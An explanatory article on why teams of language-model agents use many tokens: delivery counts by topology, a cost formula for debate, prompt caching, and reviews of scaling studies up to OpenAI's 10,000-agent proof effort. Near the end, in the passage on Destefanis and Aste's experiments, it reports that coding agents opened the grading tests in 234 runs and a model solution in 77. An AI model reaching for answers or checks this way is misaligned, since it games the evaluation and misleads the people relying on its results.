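# Communication costs in teams of language-model agents, and how selective activation and message compression reduce them

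## What agents send each other, and why the cost rises with their number

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and continues it, one small unit at a time. Since about 2023, developers have been connecting several models, or several copies of one, to work on a task together. One model might draft a plan, another write code from it and another look for mistakes. Or five copies might answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Researchers call this a multi-agent system. Each agent is a model running in its own loop, with its own instructions and working text, and sometimes with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

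Agents normally coordinate in ordinary written language. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) explains that the sender has to generate its message piece by piece, and the receiver then has to process the whole message before it can use it. If there are nine receivers, the message is processed nine times. Communication overhead is the number of messages, tokens or turns a team uses beyond what a single agent would use on the same task.

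Attempts to reduce communication costs take two forms. Selective activation runs only some of the agents, or uses only some of the links between them, for a given task or step. Message compression makes what the agents send smaller while keeping what the recipient needs. How much either can save depends on where the tokens are used.

### How a model reads, and what reading costs

Models process text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. Commercial providers usually charge several times as much for an output token as for an input token. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers generally bill these steps as output.

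A model retains nothing from one call to the next. For an agent's tenth step to take account of its first nine, the software that runs the agent has to include the record of those nine steps in the input. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied single agents that worked this way. It had eight models repair real software faults, giving the agent its full, unchanged conversation history at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the second step reads 1,000 tokens of history, the third 2,000, and the fortieth 39,000. Over forty steps the agent reads 780,000 tokens of history, although the record itself is only 40,000 tokens long. A run of S steps that each add s tokens reads s × S(S−1)/2 tokens of history, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. The study found that agents of this kind used about 3,500 times as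 many tokens as a model reasoning about code in a single turn, and that the difference came much more from input than from output.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. When a model reads a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each token and uses them to generate what comes next. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so a provider can store them, reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, and charge a reduced rate for that part. The beginning must be identical, as Parakhin (2026) points out in *Token Coherence*. If one word near the top of a prompt changes, the model has to process everything after it again.

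An agent that only adds to the end of its history meets this condition almost all the time. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating automatic checkers of agents' work, reports 97.0 million input tokens and 2.5 million output tokens for a run of 58 tasks, a ratio of nearly 39 to one, with a cache hit rate of 93 to 94%. If that rate is measured in tokens, six or seven million of the 97 million input tokens needed fresh processing.

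Caching makes a long input cheaper and faster to process, but the input takes up just as much room in the context window (the maximum length of text a model can take in at once), and the model still has to find the relevant material in it. Caching also works less well between agents than within one. If a planner and a tester each have their own role description at the top of the prompt, their prompts differ from the first line, and nothing after that can come from a shared cache, even if it is identical. A developer can avoid this by putting the shared material first and the role description last, provided that the agents run on the same model.

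### Links, rounds and deliveries

A message is content that one agent produces and another receives as input, either directly or through a shared record. A delivery is one message read by one recipient, so an agent that sends the same text to nine others produces one message and nine deliveries. Agents usually work in rounds, in which every active agent reads what it has received and responds.

The topology of a team is the graph of who may send messages to whom. In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) draw such graphs with agents as nodes and distinguish links within a round from links that carry material from one round to the next. A few shapes recur in the literature. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. In a star, a coordinator exchanges messages with all the other agents, which do not write to each other. In a complete graph, every agent writes to every other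 agent. Debate among agents usually uses a complete graph, with each agent receiving all the answers from the previous round at the start of a new one.

In a team of n agents, a chain needs n−1 deliveries per round. A star needs 2(n−1), because the coordinator sends n−1 instructions and receives n−1 replies. A complete graph needs n(n−1), because each agent reads messages from the other n−1.

| Topology | Deliveries per round | 3 agents | 6 agents | 12 agents |
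|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | n−1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Star with replies | 2(n−1) | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| Complete graph | n(n−1) | 6 | 30 | 132 |

Going from six agents to twelve a little more than doubles the traffic in a chain or a star and multiplies it by 4.4 in a complete graph.

Two agents cannot each wait to read the other's message before writing their own, so Zhang and colleagues require the links within a round to contain no loops. The agents run in some order, and within the round each reads only the messages of those before it. This allows at most n(n−1)/2 links within a round, or 66 for twelve agents. Between one round and the next, all n(n−1) links are possible. Both figures grow with the square of the number of agents.

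In a complete graph, each agent can broadcast one message, which the system copies to all the others, instead of writing n−1 separate ones. Twelve agents then write 12 messages instead of 132, which saves money because output tokens cost more than input tokens. But the agents still read n(n−1) messages, 132 in this case, and each one is added in full to the recipient's input. Most of the debate systems in this literature already broadcast, so further methods of reducing communication generally start from a baseline that includes this saving.

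Many systems instead keep a shared transcript, which each agent reads before adding its contribution, much as in a group chat. If each turn adds l tokens, a conversation of M turns involves reading l × M(M−1)/2 tokens, however many agents take part. This is the same expression as for the single agent that re-reads its own past. Adding an agent to a group chat increases the total because the agent takes additional turns. In a chain of n agents, the total likewise depends on how much of the history is passed on. If each agent passes on only its own product, there are n−1 deliveries. If each passes on the whole record so far, the last agent reads n−1 contributions and the chain as a whole has n(n−1)/2 deliveries. Knowing a system's topology is therefore of little use for estimating how many tokens its agents read without also knowing what they send each other.

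Agents may also share a file. Parakhin gives the example of five agents that work for fifty steps with a common planning document of 8,192 tokens. If the system inserts the whole document into every agent's prompt at every step, the team reads 5 × 50 × 8,192 = 2,048,000 tokens, most of them unchanged since the previous step. The system can instead put only a reference to the file, such as a name or an address, into the prompt and let agents fetch the contents when they need them. If the document changes five times and every agent fetches the original and each new version, each agent reads it six times, and the total falls to 245,760 tokens, or 12% of the original.

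That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of sending a reference. Parakhin counts how often the document enters an agent's context, but the document normally stays there as part of the history that the agent re-reads at every later step. The provider bills for it each time, though at a cached rate. The full saving is possible only if the agent also drops the old copy after use.

### The cost of a debate, step by step

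The number of deliveries can be converted into a number of tokens if the message lengths are known. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) makes this conversion for debate in *PACE*. K agents debate for T rounds. Each agent has a prompt of c tokens, containing the question and its instructions, and writes an answer of l tokens in each round. From the second round on, each agent also reads the other K−1 agents' answers from the previous round, but none from earlier rounds.

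The sum has two parts. Every agent makes T calls, and every call involves reading the prompt and writing an answer, which comes to KT(c + l). In each of the T−1 rounds after the first, each of the K agents also reads K−1 answers of l tokens, which adds (T−1)K(K−1)l. So

$$\text{cost} = KT(c+l) + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,l.$$

Take a prompt of 200 tokens, answers of 300 tokens and three rounds:

| Agents | Prompts and answers | Reading the others | Total tokens | Of which output |
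|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,500 | 3,600 | 8,100 | 2,700 |
| 6 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 | 5,400 |
| 12 | 18,000 | 79,200 | 97,200 | 10,800 |

When a team grows from three agents to twelve, it writes four times as much text but uses twelve times as many tokens. Each agent writes 900 tokens whatever the team's size, but its total use rises from 2,700 tokens to 8,100 because it has more colleagues' output to read. Reading other agents' output accounts for 44% of all tokens in the team of three and 81% in the team of twelve.

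The cost in money rises less steeply than the number of tokens, because input tokens grow fastest and are cheaper than output tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the debate costs the equivalent of 18,900 input tokens with three agents and 140,400 with twelve. The cost therefore rises by a factor of 7.4, while the number of tokens rises by a factor of twelve. Input makes up 29% of the cost with three agents and 62% with twelve.

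From the same numbers we can calculate how many independent answers would use as many tokens as a debate. One independent answer uses c + l tokens, here 500. The three-agent debate therefore uses as many tokens as 16 independent answers, the six-agent debate as many as 54, and the twelve-agent debate as many as 194. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi wanted the formula for this calculation, because an audit of published comparisons should consider what a single model would have done with the same tokens. The formula treats all answers as equal in length, but real answers vary, so it is best taken as a guide to how token use grows. In that paper's experiment, five copies of a small open model debating for three rounds used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 single answers. The formula gives anything from 15 to 55 single answers for a team of that size, depending on how long the answers are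 relative to the prompt.

That last ratio determines how large a team can grow before the tokens agents read from one another, which increase with the square of the team size, outnumber all the others. This happens when K−1 exceeds T(c + l) / ((T−1)l). With a 200-token prompt and 300-token answers, the threshold is passed at the fourth agent. With a 5,000-token prompt and the same answers, it is passed only at the twenty-eighth. In a team of six with the longer prompt, the agents' reading of one another accounts for 16% of the total, and most of the tokens come from giving each agent its own copy of the task.

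Researchers test teams on benchmarks that fall at different points on this scale. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to physics, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. HumanEval tasks require short Python functions that pass a set of tests. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each SWE-bench task supplies a real problem report from a GitHub software project, along with the project's code, and requires a change that makes the tests pass. Bai and colleagues used the benchmark's 500-problem subset, SWE-bench Verified. A GSM8K or MMLU question is a few dozen to a few hundred tokens long, so the agents' messages soon exceed it in length. On SWE-bench, the code an agent has to read can be far longer than anything the other agents write.

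Results on these tests need careful interpretation when the subject is cost. *Meta-Agent* (2026), a comparison of automatically designed teams that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, calls GSM8K "largely saturated", with every method within 4.1 points of the others. Halving the tokens while keeping the same GSM8K score is therefore not a hard test, because nearly any method keeps its score. HumanEval yields a pass rate, which, as Meiklejohn (2026) complains in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, does not measure how many tokens a team used or how many of its turns were redundant.

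The debate formula assumed that each agent reads only the latest round. Some systems keep everything, so that in round t each agent reads all K messages, its own included, from each of the t−1 rounds before. Added up over the rounds, this gives ½K²T(T−1)l tokens of reading in place of (T−1)K(K−1)l, and the cost is now quadratic in the number of rounds as well as in the number of agents. For six agents, with the same prompt and answers as before:

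| Rounds | Reading the last round only | Reading all earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27,000 | 41,400 |
| 6 | 63,000 | 180,000 |
| 12 | 135,000 | 748,800 |

The difference is tolerable in a debate of two or three rounds, but it is more than fivefold for an agent team that goes back and forth a dozen times.

Caching does help here, because a transcript that only grows at the end keeps the same beginning. Of the 712,800 tokens of history that the six agents read over twelve rounds, 118,800 are new to the agent reading them and 594,000 are repeats. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as an uncached one, the repeats cost about as much as 59,400 uncached tokens. A long shared history can therefore be cheaper than its token count suggests, while a system that rewrites or reorders the history between rounds may be charged full price for a shorter text. Because the system that uses fewer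 tokens can have the higher bill, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends logging cached and uncached input separately.

Rounds and history probably explain much of an early measurement by Zhang and colleagues. They gave MMLU questions to teams of three GPT-3.5 agents and found that various ways of connecting them used between 2 and 11.8 times as many tokens as a simple chain. Three agents make two deliveries per round in a chain and six in a complete graph, so if messages were of similar length, the links within one round could account for at most a factor of three. Any increase beyond that must come from what the agents carried from round to round, or from longer messages.

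### Duplicated input

In all these cases, the same text passes through a model more than once. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTaxo*, identify duplicated tokens as a major reason teams cost more than single agents and call them a "communication tax". They sort agents into planners, who divide up the work, reasoners, who carry it out, and verifiers, who check it, and then trace which text passes between these roles in several popular systems. A recurring source of duplication in their analysis is the reasoners' results, which a model processes again for validation. A verifier may need only one line to report that step four is wrong, but it has to read the whole solution to find the error, and a second verifier has to read it again.

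Parakhin cites duplication rates from the same study. In flat teams, where the agents talk to each other as equals, 86% of tokens were duplicates, compared with 72% in linear teams. A linear team, or chain, has the fewest deliveries of any connected team, so its high rate suggests that the number of links explains only part of the duplication, and that much of it comes from sending the task description and accumulated record along with each new piece of work.

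Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026), in *Tokenomics*, measured token use in ChatDev, a system that imitates a small software company. Its agents play roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester, and develop a program in stages through a series of dialogues. On thirty programming tasks, with GPT-5 in every role, input made up 53.9% of the tokens on average, visible output 24.4% and the model's hidden reasoning 21.6%. Writing the first version of the code took only 8.6% of the tokens, and hardly any of that was input. The review stage, in which a programmer and a reviewer pass the full code back and forth until they are satisfied, took 59.4%. Even a two-line correction requires reading the entire program, then reading it again to check the change. These averages come from one system and one model on small programs, such as a Fibonacci generator and a chess game, so the exact shares will not carry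 over to other teams.

Salim and Khatoonabadi take the ratio of input to visible output, roughly two to one, as evidence for the communication tax. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratio is low even for a single agent. The single-agent run in *Veritas* had a ratio of nearly 39 to one. An agent with a long history reads far more than it writes, even when it exchanges no messages with other agents. A high share of input therefore shows that a system re-reads a lot, but only the text itself shows whether the agents are re-reading each other's messages or their own history. A clean test would be to run a single agent on the same thirty programs and subtract its token use from the team's, which the study did not do.

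A team can even read fewer tokens than a single agent if its members divide the job between them. The debate formula describes agents who all work on the same question, so each new member adds calls. When agents split a job, the number of calls can stay the same. The single agent in the earlier example took forty steps of 1,000 tokens and read 780,000 tokens of history. Four agents that each take ten steps on independent parts of the job read 45,000 tokens each, or 180,000 in total, because none of them reads the other three agents' histories.

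If the four agents share a history, so that each sees everything the others do, an agent reads four records instead of one at each step. The team's reading rises to 720,000 tokens, which is still slightly less than the single agent needed, as long as ten steps each are enough. But if each agent takes two more steps, to report what it has done and to read what the others are planning, the total rises to 1,056,000 tokens. Those eight extra steps add a fifth to the work and nearly half to the reading, so the team reads 35% more tokens than the one agent it replaced.

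## How traffic and success change as teams grow

A topology limits how much traffic a team can produce in one round, but the team may produce less, since an agent that can write to eleven others may message only two of them. The number of rounds and the length of the messages can also change with team size. The delivery counts and the debate formula give the traffic of a team that uses every link on schedule, and experiments are needed to measure the traffic of other teams.

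In some experiments, software controls when each agent runs and what it receives, so the traffic depends largely on the researchers' settings. In others, each agent has a tool for sending messages, and the traffic depends on how often the model calls it.

### One agent against four kinds of team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT used fixed schedules to compare a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same prompts and tools. In the independent design, three agents work without contact and an aggregator joins their outputs. In the decentralised design, three agents debate in a complete graph for three rounds. The centralised design is a star, with a coordinator connected to three other agents. The hybrid design adds some direct messages between those three.

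The study tested these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one benchmark. The table gives the averages for each design. Overhead measures extra turns, where a turn is one step in which an agent reasons and responds.

| Design | Turns per task | Overhead | Messages per turn | Success rate |
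|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 0.41 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 0.39 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.24 | 45.2% |

The three kinds of team that communicate took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent, and their success rates were within 1.5 percentage points of the single agent's. The independent team did much worse, but its aggregator only joined the three outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote. Its low score is therefore not evidence against sampling several answers and choosing the most common one.

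Multiplying turns by messages per turn gives nearly the same number of messages per task for each team: 10.7 for the decentralised, 10.8 for the centralised and 10.6 for the hybrid. The hybrid team has more links than the centralised one but sent about as many messages, and it took about 17 more turns to do so. Its agents also misread messages or got out of sync more often. The figure for these coordination failures was 12.4% in the hybrid team and 1.8% in the centralised one.

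Kim and colleagues state that every design had the same budget of reasoning tokens, on average 4,800 per task, but total token use seems to have been unequal. They also report successes per thousand tokens, which fall from 67.7 for the single agent to 13.6 for the hybrid. The unit must be a mistake, because one attempt takes thousands of tokens, but the ratios and the success rates together imply that the decentralised team used 2.9 times as many tokens per task as the single agent, the centralised team 3.1 times and the hybrid 4.8 times. The step limits also suggest unequal use. The single agent could take at most ten steps, while three debating agents with three steps in each of three rounds could take 27. If the teams did have larger total budgets, their failure to beat a single agent on average is stronger evidence against them, and their gains on particular tasks are less impressive.

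### Which tasks gain and which lose

The averages combine very different results. Finance Agent contains questions for a junior financial analyst, BrowseComp-Plus requires research across many web pages, and WorkBench covers office jobs such as handling email and calendars. In PlanCraft, the agent crafts items in Minecraft, and in Terminal-Bench it completes tasks on a computer's command line.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
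|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

The largest gain over a single agent was 28 percentage points, when the centralised team raised the score on Finance Agent from 34.9% to 63.1%. The largest loss was 40 points, when the independent team lowered the score on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. The decentralised team did best on BrowseComp-Plus and WorkBench, where it scored 9.2% and 5.6% higher than the single agent in relative terms.

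Kim and colleagues use the run logs to explain the two extremes. A financial question divides easily among agents that look through the news, read the company's official filings and study its operations. A single agent does these one after another and covers less ground. PlanCraft tasks do not divide. A single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. The team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Two of the three agents were therefore doing unnecessary work, and the team had to pass messages about it.

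The small differences in the table are weak evidence. Each configuration on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench was tested on only twenty tasks, and its confidence interval is typically about 20 points either way. The average success rates in the earlier table also seem to cover fewer benchmarks than reported. The researchers describe them as averages over all six, but the single agent's 46.6% is exactly its average on the first four listed. Its average over all six would be about 45.5%.

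Kim and colleagues regard "capability saturation" as their most reliable finding, meaning that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified fit this rule. WorkBench is a mild exception, because the decentralised team improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%. The rule held in fifteen of the sixteen combinations of model and benchmark in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

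The regression behind the rule is less convincing. It represents saturation as the interaction between the single agent's score and team size, with a coefficient of −0.236. This was significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after the researchers accounted for all 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The single agent's score taken alone remained significant, but its positive coefficient only means that teams do well where one agent does well. The 45% threshold is also uncertain, because it comes from dividing another coefficient, 0.040, by 0.236, and the confidence interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. In the version of *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which is about as much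 as the evidence supports.

Their finding about tools is weaker. They argue that coordination hurts tasks with many tools most, because a team splits its budget among several agents and leaves each too little to manage the tools. But this effect was also no longer significant after the correction (p = 0.205), and the decentralised team gained on WorkBench, the benchmark with the most tools.

### How far the fitted curves hold

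To describe how turns grow with team size, Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724},$$

where T is the number of turns and n the number of agents. They report that it explains 97% of the variation. In a large team, doubling the number of agents would multiply the turns by about 3.3. The curve gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and the researchers conclude that with a fixed budget each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

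The researchers fitted the curve to averages across designs from their main experiments, which used teams of one, three and four agents, so the figures for six and ten agents are extrapolations. At three agents, the curve gives 23.6 turns, while the independent team took 11.4 and the decentralised team 26.1. At four, it gives 36.4, while the centralised team took 27.7 and the hybrid 44.3. Among teams of the same size, design alone changed the number of turns by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3. The decentralised team's average of 26.1 is close to the 27 steps that its schedule allowed, so it probably reflects the schedule more than any need to communicate.

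A smaller experiment with two Google models used teams of up to nine agents and measured success rather than turns. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in the decentralised design, and its centralised team gained little beyond five. These results are consistent with stronger models gaining less from additional agents, but not with a hard limit of three or four.

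The other curve relates the success rate S to the message density c, which is the number of messages per turn:

$$S = 0.73 + 0.28 \ln c.$$

This gives a predicted success rate of 48.0% for the decentralised team (density 0.41) and 46.6% for the centralised team (density 0.39), both close to the measured values. For the hybrid (density 0.24), it gives 33.0%, but the hybrid solved 45.2% of its tasks. This 12-point miss is serious because the study has only three designs and no other densities to test. The researchers measured one density for each design and applied it to every benchmark.

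Kim and colleagues also conclude that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn. But a logarithmic curve never levels off, and this one would give 73% success at one message per turn. No team in the study sent more than 0.41 messages per turn, so the study doesn't show what happens at higher densities.

The same limitation affects the larger model they built to predict success in any configuration. Using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, it explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out configurations. Adding sixteen parameters for message density, overhead, the single agent's score and the interactions among them raised this to 37.3%. The full model did choose the best design in 87% of held-out cases. But when the researchers tested three newer language models on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly picked the hybrid design as the best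 for all three.

The error amplification factor is 17.2 for the independent team and 4.4 for the centralised one. The researchers estimate it from the tokens in the run logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. A factor of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. They failed on 63.0% of the tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate of 53.4%.

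Using cheaper models for some roles could offset the cost of the extra turns. In a small test on BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Mixed debating teams scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

### When agents choose whom to write to

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, studied teams without a fixed schedule. They recorded 1,902 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Any agent could message any other agent or the whole team, and the logs recorded when agents sent messages and when they read and wrote files. The researchers graded each finished program with a fixed set of tests.

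The researchers used two kinds of task. In the distributed task, they split the specification of one function into four parts and divided them among the agents, without telling any agent who held which part. In the chained task, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps of a data-processing program and knew only its own steps and the one just before them. Most teams had two, four or eight agents, and some had sixteen.

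At first, messages increased about as fast as the number of links. On the distributed task, runs averaged 6.1 messages with two agents, 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. On the chained task, messages grew as team size to the power of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.17). An exponent of 2 would mean that doubling the team quadruples the messages.

This growth came mostly from agents contacting each other for the first time. Two agents form two ordered pairs of sender and recipient, four form 12, and eight form 56. On the distributed task, messages per pair fell from about 3 with two agents to 2.4 with four and 1.3 with eight. Going from four agents to eight added 44 pairs and 43 messages, about one message per new pair. In one batch of runs, 90% of the pairs that would ever be in contact had exchanged their first message within the first fifth of the messaging period. In another,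 eight-agent teams took up to three-fifths of the period to reach that point. Destefanis and Aste call this a round of introductions, although their method recorded the timing of messages but not their content. A team that makes introductions once sends far fewer messages than one in which every agent writes to every other agent in every round.

Agents with nothing to do also added to the traffic. The distributed task had only four parts, so in a team of eight, four agents held no part of the specification. Those four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

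To remove this effect, Destefanis and Aste built a chain of sixteen steps, so that every agent had at least one step even in a team of sixteen. The average number of messages was 21.4 with four agents, 47.0 with eight and 46.8 with sixteen. They conclude that adding agents to the largest teams adds no messages. The count stayed flat because the larger teams turned to broadcasts, each of which counts as one message but is delivered to many agents.

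| Per run | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to one named agent | 34.6 | 12.2 |
| Broadcasts | 12.3 | 34.0 |
| Deliveries, if all the others read each broadcast | 121 | 522 |
| Ordered pairs of agents | 56 | 240 |
| Deliveries per pair | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The number of message deliveries more than quadrupled when the team doubled, in exact proportion to the number of pairs of agents. The flat message count saved tokens on writing, where they cost most, but it doesn't show that the total cost stayed flat, because there may have been no saving on reading. The number of tokens read probably grew less than fourfold, since messages became shorter as teams grew, and agents collect their messages with a tool, so some broadcasts may have gone unread.

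### Task shape and shared files

The structure of the task strongly affected who wrote to whom. Destefanis and Aste counted two agents as in sustained contact if at least one sent the other two or more messages. On the distributed task, the average agent in a team of eight had 5.5 such partners out of a possible seven. On the chained task, it had 3.0, because each agent mainly needed to agree on a data format with its neighbours. With sixteen agents on the chained task, the average fell to 0.28 out of fifteen, and nearly all other communication went by broadcast or through files. These teams had the same model and the same freedom to write to anyone, so a developer who budgets for every agent to message every other may be including links that the task does not need.

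Naming one agent as coordinator in its instructions did not concentrate messages on that agent or reliably improve success. Messages follow a star pattern, in which agents communicate through the coordinator, only if the software enforces it.

Files can replace much of the messaging. An agent writes a file once, and the others read it when they need it. The researchers compared teams that could use files as they liked with teams that had to put everything they shared into files. On the distributed task with eight agents, the requirement cut output tokens by about 42% and the cached context that agents re-read from about 10.5 million tokens per run to 6.6 million. On the chained task, the requirement raised output tokens by 17% with four agents and by 10% with eight. Agents on a chain already pass their work along in files, so the rule only added more of them. With sixteen agents, it raised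 the tokens per run from 333,000 to 578,000, and every run succeeded with or without it.

More messages did not always lead to agreement. On an eight-step invoice calculation, teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one agent for each step, sent more messages than the teams of four that succeeded, but failed all ten runs at the same point. The agent calculating tax had instructions to pass on unrounded figures, and the next agent had instructions to round everything once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent had both instructions. Messages about rounding appear in all ten transcripts from the teams of eight, but the two steps never matched.

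Destefanis and Aste collected part of their data twice, with identical prompts and the same model, and the results varied between sessions, mostly on the distributed task. The exponent was 1.92 and 1.93 for the chained task, but 1.76 and 2.44 for the distributed task. In one configuration, the average number of messages was 31.4 in the first session and 2.0 in the second. A single run, or even a single batch of runs, may therefore give a poor estimate of a team's communication costs.

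The set-up was also flawed because the agents could access the tests and a model solution. They opened the tests in 234 runs and the solution in 77. The researchers report that their main results hold without the affected runs. They also repeated the eight-agent distributed task 244 times with those files out of reach, and again found that naming a coordinator made no difference and that requiring files replaced most of the messages. They did not repeat the experiments on team size, so the growth figures come only from the original runs.

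### Tokens per agent and tokens per task

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, counted tokens instead of messages. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew, were lowest at about eight agents for seven of the applications and at six for the other, and then rose. They describe the region around eight agents as the efficient one.

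That conclusion depends on dividing by the number of agents. Every team builds the same application, so what matters to the person paying is the total, and the total rose throughout. By that measure, the cheapest team has one agent. A fall in tokens per agent does not even require the agents to help each other. Suppose that some work, such as planning the application, costs F tokens whatever the size of the team, that each agent's own work costs a, and that reading one another costs b for each pairing, so that the total is F + an + bn². Tokens per agent are then

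$$\frac{F}{n} + a + bn,$$

which is lowest when n is the square root of F/b. If the planning costs 64 times as much as b, the lowest point is at eight agents, simply because eight agents share the fixed cost. Wu and colleagues are clear that their measure leaves out the quality of the application, and that token use only stands in for the cost of coordination, because they cannot separate the two.

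They then designed a team in which specialist agents communicate mainly through a coordinator. This team made fewer model calls than MetaGPT, an established system with roles like those in a software company (10 instead of 15), but used four times as many tokens (7,637 instead of 1,896). It also completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT. Limiting the links between agents reduces the number of exchanges, but each exchange can become longer.

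Few companies publish figures from systems in everyday use, but in a 2025 account of its research system, Anthropic reported that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By these figures, a multi-agent system uses a little less than four times as many tokens as a single agent, which is within the range of 2.9 to 4.8 times implied by the results of Kim and colleagues. The comparison is rough, since people presumably give chats, agents and teams different jobs.

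Anthropic considers teams worthwhile when the result is valuable and the work divides into many parallel parts, and says most coding tasks have fewer such parts than research does. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that two models working together on code did worse than one. This agrees with the small losses on SWE-bench Verified, though both results cover only teams of two to four agents.

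### Teams of a hundred and teams of ten thousand

In a large team, agents cannot all read every message, because the messages would soon fill their context windows. One alternative is for each agent to write only to a few neighbours, so that information travels across the network in several steps. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested this on problems from distributed computing, including ones in which the agents have to choose a single leader or sort themselves into groups so that no two neighbours are in the same group.

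On networks of 4 to 16 agents, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of the problems. The success rate of an older and cheaper model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell steadily to nearly zero as networks grew from 20 to 100 agents. Some teams settled on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbours, or accepted incorrect information from them.

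The scoring makes the fall look steeper, because a run succeeds only if the whole network satisfies the conditions, and one wrong agent can make it fail. If each agent independently answered correctly 99% of the time, a hundred agents would all be right in 37% of runs. At 95%, they would all be right in fewer than 1%. Success would therefore fall as networks grow even if communication worked equally well at every size. Models have also improved a great deal since, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

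OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a far larger team of agents proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI divided the agents into groups, gave different groups different versions of the problem, and let agents send messages only within their own group. A group with about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

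After some time, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to consolidate the most useful insights from each group, and put them into new prompts to share ideas between groups. Agents therefore got a digest of other groups' findings and did not have to read their messages. The successful group received this kind of guidance.

During this work, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens. With 10,000 agents, that is roughly 270 messages each, or three an hour, though the averages are approximate because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem while the work was under way. The agents wrote about 48,000 output tokens for every message sent, so unless the messages were extremely long, nearly all the output went to the agents' own work rather than messages.

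It is harder to estimate how much the agents read. Ten thousand agents form almost 100 million ordered pairs, so if each of the 2.7 million messages went to one agent, fewer than 3% of the pairs were ever in contact. If every message went to the whole group, each agent received 2.7 million messages. At only 100 tokens per message, that is 270 million tokens, far more than a context window holds. The real arrangement must have been somewhere in between, but OpenAI does not report who received each message or the number of input tokens, so the public message count is not enough to calculate the team's communication overhead.

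The cost is also uncertain. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used for all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. However, OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model whose price is unknown, and the calculation excludes input tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

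Very large teams are better suited to searching for a proof than to solving the problems that Grötschla and colleagues set. The agents do not all have to agree, and thousands can follow wrong ideas without harming the result, as long as one line of work succeeds and a computer can check it. But OpenAI has not reported how smaller groups did on the same question, so it is unclear how many of the 10,000 agents the proof needed. Nearly 100 agents found a solution to a related problem, in which the fluid has no viscosity, in about 50 hours.

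## What a message must carry to be worth sending

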